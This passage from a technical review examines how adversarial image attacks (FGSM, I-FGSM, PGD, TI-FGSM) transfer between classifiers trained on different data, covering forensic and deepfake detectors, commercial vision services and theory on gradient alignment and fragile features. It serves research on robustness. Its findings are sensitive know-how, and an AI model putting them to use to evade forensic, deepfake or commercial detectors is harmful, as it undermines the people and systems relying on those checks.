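Chance alone can therefore stop most attacks of this kind from transferring. In the forensic study, the weaker I-FGSM attack also stopped as soon as it fooled the source, and it transferred between detectors trained on different photographs at rates from 0% to 7.7%. The difference in data may not explain these low rates, since the rate was only 8% between digit networks trained on identical data. Chance may not explain them either, since the rate between CIFAR-10 networks trained on identical data was 36%. Separating the two explanations would require measuring transfer between forensic detectors trained on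 the same photographs.

How well an attack transferred depended much more on the original image than on the perturbation. On MNIST, the share of target networks fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the adversarial images, but the standard deviation among the 100 versions of one digit averaged only 0.02. Most digits were hard to perturb in a way that fooled any network, though some could easily be made to fool many.

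The CIFAR-10 result is less precise than one would expect from 10,000 adversarial images, because they came from only 100 photographs. The standard deviation was 0.45 overall and 0.19 among images made from the same photograph, so the average of 36% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The overall standard deviation is also hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's statement that perfect transfer was extremely rare. The largest possible standard deviation for an average of 0.36 is 0.48, so a value of 0.45 means that most images must have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none.

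A second CIFAR-10 source network differed from the first only in its starting weights. Matching adversarial images built on the two networks had the same outcome, success or failure, in 80% of untargeted cases. Most of that agreement came from images that fooled no target, and excluding them lowered it to 27%. An experiment with a single source network, as in each forensic pairing, can therefore give a result that would change if that network were retrained from different starting weights.

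### Separate samples from one collection

The training data differ least when the source and target networks are trained on different examples from the same collection. Szegedy and colleagues tested this case in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), searching for the smallest change to each image that would fool the source. They report that a "relatively large fraction" of the altered images also fooled networks trained from scratch on a set that shared no examples with the source's. They took this as a sign that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to one selection of training data.

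In a larger test, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning*) split the MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained five kinds of classifier on each set, which gave 25 classifiers. The five kinds were a neural network with four convolutional layers, logistic regression (which takes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class), a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method (which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images).

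For each classifier, 10,000 adversarial images were made from the test set and tried on the four others of the same kind. The attacks were tuned to fool the source classifier almost every time. For the neural networks, the images were made using FGSM with ε = 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. At least 49% of the images transferred between every pair of neural networks, and more than 94% between every pair of logistic regressions. Transfer was lower among support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

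Logistic regression gives the clearest measure of how much transfer falls when the training sample changes. Its training problem has essentially one best solution, so random starting weights make little difference, and the drop in transfer, at most about 6 points, is mostly due to the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates why the drop is small. Its two logistic regressions, trained on different subsets of MNIST threes and sevens, learned similar weights, and an attack on such a classifier depends on little else.

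Papernot and colleagues did not train two neural networks on the same 10,000 images with different starting weights, so the effect of changing the sample on transfer between neural networks is unknown. Their transfer rate of at least 49% with disjoint data is much higher than the 8% that Katzir and Elovici found with identical data. Disjoint data cannot have helped the attacker, so the more likely reason is that FGSM changed nearly every pixel by up to 77 grey levels, whereas the boundary attack made its changes as small as it could. Comparing the two studies is therefore more informative about the attacks than about the training sets.

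### Same task, images from different websites

An attacker who cannot obtain any of the target's data has to collect their own. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, simulated this by gathering photographs from Bing and Google. "DUMB" stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the three things they allowed to differ between source and target.

They used three two-class tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, they collected about 14,000 photographs on average from each search engine, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, then picked 10,000 of the rest at random and used 70% of those for training. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, all convolutional networks, with four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 networks per task. They then used each network as the source of attacks on all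 24.

The seven optimisation-based attacks included I-FGSM, called BIM there, and TI-FGSM, a version designed to transfer better by making the changes less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The researchers tuned each attack to fool its source network as often as possible while keeping the average SSIM, the index of visual similarity, at 0.4 or higher. This is a loose limit, since identical images have an SSIM of 1. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, or 77 grey levels, as in the digit experiment.

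All the attacks did better when the source and target networks shared an architecture, whether their training photographs came from the same search engine or different ones. When the architectures differed, the attacks almost always failed. On the task of telling men from women, TI-FGSM fooled the target nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions, probably the four with a shared architecture. If so, using photographs from a different search engine barely reduced that attack's success rate.

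The experiment's design may make the data seem less important than they are. It used only one network for each combination of search engine, architecture and balance, so when all three matched, the source and the target were the same network. The best case therefore measures an attack with full access rather than transfer. A better baseline is the case where only the class balance differed, because those networks were at least trained separately.

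The second is that the researchers fine-tuned networks already trained on other images. If all copies of an architecture began from the same published weights, as is common, then a "Bing" network and a "Google" network with that architecture had most of their training in common. Networks with different architectures could not share starting weights, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from this difference.

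Transfer also varied with the difficulty of the task. Attacks transferred poorly for bicycles and motorbikes, where the networks' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every label is right) were between 0.96 and 0.99, and well for men and women, where the scores were between 0.82 and 0.95. Alecci and colleagues infer that less accurate networks are easier to fool. There were only three tasks, so other differences between the photographs could explain the pattern just as well.

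To test the effect of the data source directly, the paper compares attacks from Bing networks to Google networks with attacks in the opposite direction, at a class balance of 20/80. For men and women, attacks on the Google networks did better, and those networks were also less accurate. For cats and dogs, the distributions of success rates almost overlapped, although this is the task for which the paper reports a statistically significant difference. The test cannot show how much mismatched data reduced transfer, because the data are mismatched in both directions and there is no comparison with matched data.

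Class balance had a clearer effect. When the target was trained on four times as many photographs of women as of men, TI-FGSM could always make it mislabel men, whatever the balance of the source's data, but making it mislabel women was extremely hard. This difference matters for tasks such as malware detection, where one class is rare, and an average over both classes would hide it.

The study also tested six alterations that used no network, including blurring, random noise, inverted colours and a black square placed over part of the image. These outperformed the seven optimised attacks in 79 of 336 head-to-head comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. Most of these cases occurred when the architectures differed. An attack that does less damage than a blur or a black square gains little from its source network, even if its success rate is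 above zero.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used the same three tasks and raised the number of targets to 240 per task by training them in ten different ways. Nine of the ten added altered images to the training data as a defence. TI-FGSM again transferred best, while in 24% of evaluations I-FGSM succeeded less than 5% of the time. These evaluations cover all eight combinations of conditions and may include defended targets, so they don't show how much of I-FGSM's failure to transfer comes from differences in the training data.

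### When only the attacked images change

An attack reported as "cross-dataset" may not involve models trained on different data. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the same framework to five detectors of faked faces. They attacked images from two collections, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-V2, but trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++, so the source and target models always shared their training data.

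The attacks could change each pixel by up to 9 grey levels. PGD, which is I-FGSM with a random start, used four steps. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each detector misclassified:

| Attacked images | Target | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same detector as the source | 99.6 | 71.7 |
| FaceForensics++ | Other architectures | 89.8 | 56.5 |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Same detector as the source | 65.1 | 48.4 |
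| Celeb-DF-V2 | Other architectures | 66.7 | 49.2 |

PGD's success fell by more than 34 points even on the detector that supplied the gradients, so a failure to transfer cannot explain the fall. On Celeb-DF-V2, the attack did slightly better against other architectures than against its source. The detectors were also much less reliable on those images before any attack, and the success rates include images that a detector had already misclassified.

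Every source network in the experiment by Serrano and colleagues was trained on data from the defender's own collection, so the experiment does not test their conclusion that attackers can do significant damage without the defender's data distribution. It does show that PGD attacks could transfer between different architectures at a rate of almost 90% when the training data were identical.

### Commercial services with their own labels

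The gap is larger when the target is a commercial image service, whose training data, architecture and labels the attacker doesn't know. Besides its test without gradients, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* measured ordinary transfer attacks on services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba.

For object recognition, the researchers trained their source models on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 photographs in each. The attacker and the services therefore had little in common beyond the general task and a familiar kind of photograph. The researchers combined three depths of ResNet, with and without pretraining on all of ImageNet, with three versions of the training data and nine attacks, and tested each of the 162 combinations on 200 images.

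A service may return several labels for one image, such as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball" for a photograph of a baseball. To count successful attacks, the researchers listed the labels that fitted each of their ten classes and set a minimum confidence for each service. They counted an image as misclassified if none of the fitting labels reached that minimum. This count can include images that the service had mislabelled before the attack.

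Averaged over all the combinations, the services misclassified these shares of the adversarial images:

| Service | Objects | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate test on photographs of faces, in which the source and the service chose between the same two labels. Google did not offer this function. Transfer rates were no higher with shared labels, and for Baidu and Amazon they were lower than for objects. The two tasks count errors differently, so differences in labels may still matter, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the low rates.

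The averages include weak attacks, so an attacker who chose a stronger one would do better than the average. On objects, FGSM did about 7 percentage points better than PGD and about 12 points better than three attacks that search for the smallest successful change.

The source model's training made much less difference than which service received the images. For object recognition, the service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding whether the source was pretrained on ImageNet, and whether its training data included distorted or adversarial images, raised this to only 65.6%. Adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%.

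More training data did not reliably help the attacker either. Source models pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, but their adversarial images fooled the services 1.8 percentage points less often on objects and 1.3 to 1.9 points more often on faces. When the source's training data were already this far from the target's, moving them a little closer had almost no effect. The study does not separate the effect of data from that of architecture, because nobody outside the companies knows what data or architecture the services used.

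### Different kinds of images and different tasks

Some attacks made with one kind of image also work on networks trained on another. Alecci and colleagues report that Naseer and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations on paintings, cartoons or medical images, and that these misled networks trained to recognise the everyday objects in ImageNet. If this holds generally, an attacker may not need any images of the kind the target classifies.

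As the deepfake experiment shows, such a result is evidence of transfer between distant training sets only if the source network itself was trained on paintings. An attacker may instead develop the perturbation on paintings but take the gradients from a network trained on the target's own data. The source and target training sets are then close, even if the paintings are very different from both.

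The 2021 network-traffic experiment used source and target models trained for unrelated tasks, such as classifying device traffic and classifying domain names. The two models shared only the two-class format and, in some tests, the architecture. No attack fooled the target on more than 20% of inputs.

### Is the fall steady?

The table sets the main measurements in order of the distance between training sets. All of them concern untargeted attacks.

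| Difference in training data | Study | Attack | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, digits | Katzir and Elovici | Stops at the boundary | 8% |
| None, CIFAR-10 | Katzir and Elovici | Stops at the boundary | 36% |
| Disjoint samples, digits | Papernot and colleagues | FGSM, 77 grey levels | at least 49% |
| Other photographs, median filter | Barni and colleagues | I-FGSM, 2.55 grey levels | 84.5–94.1% |
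| Other photographs, resizing | Barni and colleagues | I-FGSM, 2.55 grey levels | 0.2–69.2% |
| Unknown data, commercial services | *Transfer Attacks Revisited* | Average of nine attacks | 6.4–23.2% |
| Unrelated tasks, same architecture | Nowroozi and colleagues | I-FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.5–4.8% |

Attack success does not fall steadily as the training data grow further apart. The lowest rate for identical data is below the highest rate for commercial services, and the highest rate in the table is for networks trained on different collections of photographs. Transfer is low when the tasks are unrelated or the attacker knows nothing about the target. When the datasets are more similar, success depends more on the strength of the attack and the weakness of the target than on the distance between the datasets.

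No experiment here increases the distance between training sets in stages while keeping the attack, distortion and architecture fixed. Differences in those factors could therefore mask a gradual decline in the table's transfer results. Medical imaging studies also test transfer between models trained on disjoint datasets, but they too use their own tasks and attacks.

The effect of changing the architecture varies just as much. In the DUMB experiments, changing the architecture reduced transfer clearly more than changing the search engine did, but this comparison needs caution because networks of one architecture may have shared their early training. In the forensic tests that started from the RAISE collection, success rates for median filtering were similar after a change of data (84.5%) and a change of architecture (82.5%). For resizing, they were 69.2% after a change of data and 0.2% after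 a change of architecture.

The digit experiments by Papernot and colleagues also suggest that transfer falls more when the type of classifier changes than when the training sample does. When all the classifiers learned from the same 50,000 images, the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial images, depending on which classifier was used to make them. Between neural networks trained on disjoint data, the minimum was 49%. The comparison is rough, because ε was 0.25 in the test across classifier types instead of 0.3, and the range seems to include images made using the neural network itself.

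A different type of classifier can also be easier to fool than a network with the same design as the source. Katzir and Elovici tested their adversarial digits on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, trained on the same data. The images fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the convolutional networks that matched the source in everything but starting weights. Papernot and colleagues also found that decision trees were the most vulnerable of their targets, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of adversarial images. Neither result includes a random-noise control, so these classifiers may be sensitive to any change in the pixels, not just adversarial ones.

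## Why does a perturbation that fools one network fail on another?

A transfer attack follows the source network's gradient, so a difference in training data matters only if it gives the two networks different gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018; presented at USENIX Security 2019) expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on digits and Android apps.

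### The first-order account

Let gₛ be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the input, gₜ the gradient of the target's loss, and δ the attacker's change to the input. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so the target's loss rises by about

δ · gₜ

This is the inner product: multiply the change to each pixel by the target's gradient at that pixel, and add up the results. The attacker cannot see gₜ and instead chooses δ to make δ · gₛ as large as possible. The best choice depends on which measure of distortion has a limit, written ε:

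| Limit on | Best change on the source | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | ε × gₛ / ‖gₛ‖ | ε × ‖gₜ‖ × cos θ |
| Largest change | ε × sign(gₛ) | ε × sign(gₛ) · gₜ |
| Sum of absolute changes | All of ε on the pixel with the largest gradient | ε × the target's gradient at that pixel, with the source's sign |

The second row is one step of I-FGSM. The third is close to what JSMA does on a two-class detector.

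In the first row, ‖gₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target could raise its loss by ε × ‖gₜ‖, and the transferred attack raises it by cos θ times as much. This factor, called the gradient alignment, is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the attack makes the target more confident in the correct label.

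According to the formula, an attack can fail to transfer because the two networks' gradients are badly aligned or because the target's gradient is small. Demontis and colleagues add a third reason, the roughness of the source's loss surface. An iterative attack climbs this surface towards a peak. If training the source on another sample of the same kind of data would move the peak, the target is unlikely to share it. They measured this sensitivity to the training sample as the variance of the source's loss at a given input across ten training sets.

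### How well the three quantities predicted transfer

The digit experiment used the eights and nines from MNIST. The researchers trained each target classifier on 5,900 images and each source classifier on 5,900 others. They compared five types of classifier, including linear support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a classifier from fitting its sample too closely. The attacks pushed each image as far into the wrong class as an L2 limit allowed, rather than stopping at the boundary.

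Gradient alignment predicted transfer well. Across source-target pairs, the average cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one.

The size of the target's gradient predicted its vulnerability only among classifiers of the same type. Within each type, the weakly regularised version always had larger gradients and was easier to fool directly, but the classifier with the largest gradients, a logistic regression, was not the most vulnerable. As predicted, attacks transferred less well from source models with a more variable loss. The main findings also held on Android malware, where the attack could only add features to an app, and no more than 30.

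Regularisation changes the size of the gradients, their alignment and the roughness of the loss together, so the correlations in this experiment cannot show which of them causes transfer.

Training a classifier on a different sample from the same collection can change its gradient almost completely or hardly at all, depending on how closely the classifier fits its sample. For two weakly regularised linear support vector machines, trained on different images of the same two digits, the average cosine between their gradients was only 0.14. For two strongly regularised ones it was 0.88. The neural networks fell in between, at 0.65 without regularisation and 0.80 with it.

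Good alignment does not guarantee transfer if the change is small. Between the two unregularised neural networks, the target's error depended heavily on the L2 limit:

| L2 limit | Root mean square change, grey levels | Error under direct attack | Error under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 31–34% | 10–11% |
| 2 | 18 | 90% | 54–60% |
| 5 | 46 | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover source networks trained on all of the attacker's images and on a fifth of them. The attack worked almost as well with a fifth of the images.

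Demontis and colleagues also found why random forests, which Katzir and Elovici's digits often fooled, are easy to fool. In one tree, a branch tested whether a pixel's value was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross such a threshold in most trees. On the Android data, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

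### A linear example

Whether a dense or a sparse attack transfers better depends on how the two networks differ. Suppose two linear classifiers each compute a weighted sum of four features and change their label when that score falls by 2. The source classifier's weights are (4, 1, 1, 1) and the target's are (0.5, 2, 2, 2).

A sign step lowers every feature by the same amount *s*. The source's score falls by 7*s*, so the smallest step that fools the source is 2/7, or about 0.286. That step lowers the target's score by 6.5 × 0.286 = 1.86, which is slightly too little to fool the target. A step of 0.35 lowers the scores by 2.45 and 2.28 and fools both networks.

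A sparse attack lowers only the first feature, which has the most influence on the source. Lowering it by 0.5 reduces the source's score by 2 but the target's by only 0.25. To fool the target this way, the attacker would have to lower the feature by 4, eight times as much.

Now give the target the weights (4, −1, −1, −1). The change to the first feature lowers its score by 2 and fools it. The sign step hardly works, because the last three features now push the score back up:

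| Attack on the source | Source's score falls by | Target (0.5, 2, 2, 2) | Target (4, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by 0.286 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Every feature by 0.35 | 2.45 | 2.28 | 0.35 |
| First feature by 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Distortion does not explain the reversal. The root mean square change is 0.286 for the smaller sign step and 0.25 for the sparse attack, and both attacks stop exactly at the source network's decision boundary.

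Neither attack necessarily transfers better. A sign step transfers when most of the features that matter to the target have gradients of the same sign in both networks, while a sparse change transfers when the same few features matter most in both. If median-filter detectors resemble the first target, that would explain why JSMA did poorly on them and I-FGSM often succeeded, but nobody has compared their gradients.

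According to Gu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues (2019) observed that different networks rely on different regions of an image, and designed TI-FGSM for that reason. Such a difference should make an attack transfer less well if it concentrates on the pixels the source network relies on most.

The example also shows that the cosine can mislead. It is 0.52 for the first target and 0.68 for the second, yet the sign step transfers far better to the first. The cosine is the right measure only for attacks with an L2 limit. For a sign step, the corresponding fraction of the direct attack's effect is

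sign agreement = sign(gₛ) · gₜ / (sum of the absolute values in gₜ)

which is 6.5/6.5 = 1 for the first target and 1/7 = 0.14 for the second. Demontis and colleagues mention that the definition of alignment changes slightly for other kinds of perturbation. In this example the change reverses the ranking.

### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Adversarial images often transfer better from one network to another than in the reverse direction, even though the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients is the same either way. In *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) ran I-FGSM between ImageNet networks, limiting perturbations to 15 grey levels. Of the images built on DenseNet-121, 58.7% fooled the older VGG-13, but only 15.9% of those built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. Wu and Zhu conclude that explanations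 based on similarity are limited because they cannot account for this asymmetry.

The objection applies only to the cosine. In the first-order account, success also depends on how far the target is from changing its label, which differs between networks. In the linear example, a sign step computed on the classifier with weights (4, 1, 1, 1) just fails on the one with weights (0.5, 2, 2, 2). The smallest step that fools the second classifier is 2/6.5 = 0.308, which lowers the first classifier's score by 7 × 0.308 = 2.15 and so fools it too. The results differ because the first classifier's boundary is slightly nearer, even though the signs agree perfectly.

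For minimal-distortion attacks under the L2 norm, one-way transfer is unavoidable in this account. Let dₛ and dₜ be the distances from an image to the two networks' boundaries, each measured along that network's own gradient. An attack that stops at the source's boundary covers a distance dₛ, of which only dₛ × cos θ counts towards the target's boundary. It transfers if

dₛ × cos θ ≥ dₜ

Unless the gradients are perfectly aligned, cos θ is below 1, so this cannot hold in both directions for the same image. Attacks transfer better from the network that is harder to fool to the one that is easier to fool.

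With a fixed budget, the condition becomes ε × cos θ ≥ dₜ, so the source's distance no longer matters. Wu and Zhu used a fixed budget, so by this formula DenseNet-121 should have been hard to fool. But images built on ResNet-18 fooled it 49.2% of the time. VGG-13 was a poor source in general, fooling the four networks outside its own family at rates between 10.8% and 26.8%. Its low success against DenseNet-121 is therefore more likely due to VGG-13's gradients than to DenseNet-121's resistance.

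Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial images made using VGG networks transferred well with every attack they tried. Wu and Zhu's VGG networks used batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

By the same arithmetic, an attack on the forensic detectors needs little sign agreement to transfer. One or two steps of 0.255 grey levels usually fooled the resizing detectors, and the stronger attack moved each pixel by 2.55. A sign agreement of 0.1 is therefore enough if the target's boundary is one step away, or 0.2 if it is two steps away. Attacks computed on the VISION detector fooled the RAISE detector on only 0.2% of patches, so the agreement was probably even lower on nearly all of them. This estimate assumes that the detectors are roughly linear over these distances and that the RAISE detector was as easy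 to fool on VISION patches as on its own.

### What networks learn from their data

Training data affect the gradient because a network uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people do not notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call many of these patterns "non-robust features", which are highly predictive but can be reversed by a small change to the image. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses them should fool both.

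Their evidence includes an experiment that Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, later repeated. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Alter each training image until that classifier gives it the next label in the list, and store it under the new label. A photograph of a cat, for example, still looks like a cat but now counts as a deer.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images alone and test it on ordinary photographs.

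When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, the new classifier correctly labelled 23.7% of ordinary photographs if the attack limited how much any single pixel could change, and 33.2% if it limited the L2 norm of the perturbation. Random guessing would give 10%. Every training image had the wrong label for the object it visibly showed, so the classifier must have learned something about the real classes from the perturbations.

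The network may have learned some robust patterns as well as fragile ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint versions of robust patterns could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that useful fragile patterns exist than of how much of the accuracy they explain.

Whether an attack transfers between networks trained on different data depends partly on where the fragile patterns come from. Suppose one collection of edited photographs contains a compression trace that happens to predict the label. A network trained on this collection may use the trace, but one trained on data without that correlation would not learn to, so an attack on the trace would not transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many fragile features respond to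 small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Any collection of dog and cat photographs contains those parts, so attacks on these features should transfer even when the training data differ.

The forensic results fit both ideas. Stronger I-FGSM attacks on median-filter detectors transferred well between RAISE and VISION, as expected if the detectors had learned traces of the filter itself. Attacks on the VISION resizing detector hardly transferred, which would make sense if it had learned patterns specific to the VISION photographs. Testing this would require identifying those patterns and removing them from one collection.

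### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Networks can also have weaknesses that come from neither kind of pattern. Nakkiran showed this by designing an attack that avoids what other networks have in common. At each step, the attack lowers the sum of one network's loss for a chosen wrong label and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label. This pushes the image towards the wrong label on the first network while keeping the others right.

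All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and they differed only in their random starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. A transfer counted only if the new network gave the chosen wrong label:

| Limit | Attack | Success on source | Success on new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, 8 grey levels | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
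| Largest change, 8 grey levels | Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2 norm, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2 norm, 2.5 | Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% |

This evidence comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. Removing the shared part of the perturbation nearly eliminated transfer, while the networks, data and distortion limits stayed the same. Transfer can therefore be near zero even between networks with identical architecture and data, so a near-zero rate doesn't prove that two networks have little in common.

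When Nakkiran repeated the three-step experiment with these images, using an attack that limited the largest change to any pixel, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It had learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, and the perturbations had taught it nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took the result as further evidence that the ones that transfer do come from such features.

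*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" when they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of features of the data.

Nakkiran's second experiment shows how a training sample can create such blind spots. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands very large changes to the pixels. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

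The weakness came from memorising the errors in a particular sample. A network trained on another sample would have memorised different errors, so an attack on the first network might well fail on the second. Nakkiran did not test this, but such a failure would be consistent with the digit experiment of Demontis and colleagues, where the classifiers that fitted their samples most closely had the worst-aligned gradients.

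### Directions that two networks share

An attack does not have to follow the gradient exactly, so it has more than one way to transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular changes fool a network. They proved that if each change must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them, rounded down (and never more than the number of pixels). If the perturbation can be five times as large as the attacker needs along the gradient, α = 1/5 is enough, and up to 25 perpendicular directions can work.

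The search used pairs of digit networks and an L2 limit of 5, or about 46 grey levels per pixel. For two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, an average of 44 directions fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the source and 2 of these also fooled the target. The often-quoted estimate of 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to fully connected networks and very large changes.

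A one-shot variant of JSMA, also tested on the malware data, sorts the most salient features into separate groups of at most ten and flips one group at a time. On average, 42 groups fooled the source and 22 of them also fooled the target, about the same proportion as for the fully connected digit networks. Flipping ten features at random did no more damage than leaving the input unchanged. This saliency-map attack transferred quite well, although the networks were trained for the same task on the same data.

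Shared adversarial directions help an attacker only if the two networks' decision boundaries are at similar distances from the input. For one pair of digit networks, the source's boundary was at an L2 distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary differed from it by an average of 0.32. Going about a fifth further than needed to fool the source would therefore have been enough, on average, to fool the target. These distances were only measured, and no one moved the boundaries to see whether transfer changed.

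Some of the perturbation directions that fool several networks come straight from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average images of a three and a seven, in both directions, and added a small multiple of it to the test digits. This attack uses no network. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Attackers who collect their own threes and sevens would get almost the same average images, which may be why attacks transfer so readily between networks trained on separate samples of digits.

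### The XOR case, in which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell threes from sevens. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of gradient-based adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed the data so that transfer would fail.

Next they marked two pixels near the centre of each image, allowing pixel values to be negative. In a three, one of the two pixels was positive and the other negative, while in a seven both had the same sign. The label therefore depended on whether the signs differed, which is the XOR operation. The product of the two pixels gave the label perfectly, but neither pixel on its own gave any information about it.

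The linear model can only add up pixels, so it ignored the mark and kept using the shape of the digit. The quadratic model used the product. An ordinary gradient attack still fooled the linear model easily, and changing the signs of the central pixels easily fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, and fooling both required combining the two attacks.

In the first-order account, the mark made the two models' gradients almost perpendicular, because the linear model's gradient is close to zero at the two central pixels, where the quadratic model's gradient is concentrated.

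The experiment changed the data directly, but both models had the same training set. They differed in the kind of pattern each could learn. A similar split could arise between networks of one architecture if only the target's training data contained the two-pixel mark. The source would then not learn to use those pixels, so an attacker could not discover their importance from it. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether any real dataset behaves like this, but do not answer.

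### Smoother gradients

Part of a network's gradient can be noise that varies from one point to the next and has no counterpart in other networks. Wu and Zhu reduced this noise by averaging the source's gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image:

G(x) = average of g(x + σξ)

Here ξ is random Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the original gradient did, and averaging over more copies increased the similarity further.

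They then split one network's gradient into the smooth part G and a perpendicular remainder. A small step in either direction changed the label on the source network, but only the step along G kept much of its effect on another network. Replacing the gradient in FGSM and I-FGSM with its average improved transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Since only the attack changed, this is good evidence that a rough gradient reduces transfer.

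A lack of smoothness in the source network may also explain why attacks built on Wu and Zhu's deeper networks transferred less well. On MNIST, with FGSM at 40 grey levels, images built on a network without hidden layers fooled one with eight hidden layers in 64.4% of cases, while attacks in the other direction succeeded in 31.2%. Wu and Zhu varied depth but did not vary smoothness directly, and they say they do not fully understand the effect.

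Another way to smooth the source is to train it on adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet-50 sources trained to resist changes up to a given L2 norm. Their attack combined three extensions of I-FGSM and had to produce a chosen wrong label, with a limit of 16 grey levels. The table shows its success for different levels of robustness in the source:

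| Target | Ordinary source | Robust to 0.1 | Robust to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is the most relevant target here because it learned from captioned images instead of ImageNet labels. Although its architecture and training both differed from the source network's, changing only how the source was trained raised the attack's success rate from almost nothing to more than a quarter.

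Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while a very robust one ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. They varied the robustness of the source network, so its effect on transfer is well supported. The overlap of features is their interpretation, but it has some support, since attacks aimed at a network's internal features also transferred best from slightly robust sources.

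### Smoothness against alignment

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the rise and fall in transfer to two opposing effects of adversarially training the source network. Stronger adversarial training makes the source smoother, which improves transfer, but it also makes the source's gradient less aligned with those of ordinary networks, which reduces transfer. The first effect is larger when the training is mild, and the second is larger when it is strong.

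The measure of smoothness here is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. A smaller value means a smoother network, one whose gradient changes more slowly as the image changes. A formula that builds on earlier work by Yang and colleagues gives a minimum probability of transfer based on smoothness and the cosine. Because it uses the lowest cosine in the data, which a few unusual images can make very small, the formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting a success rate.

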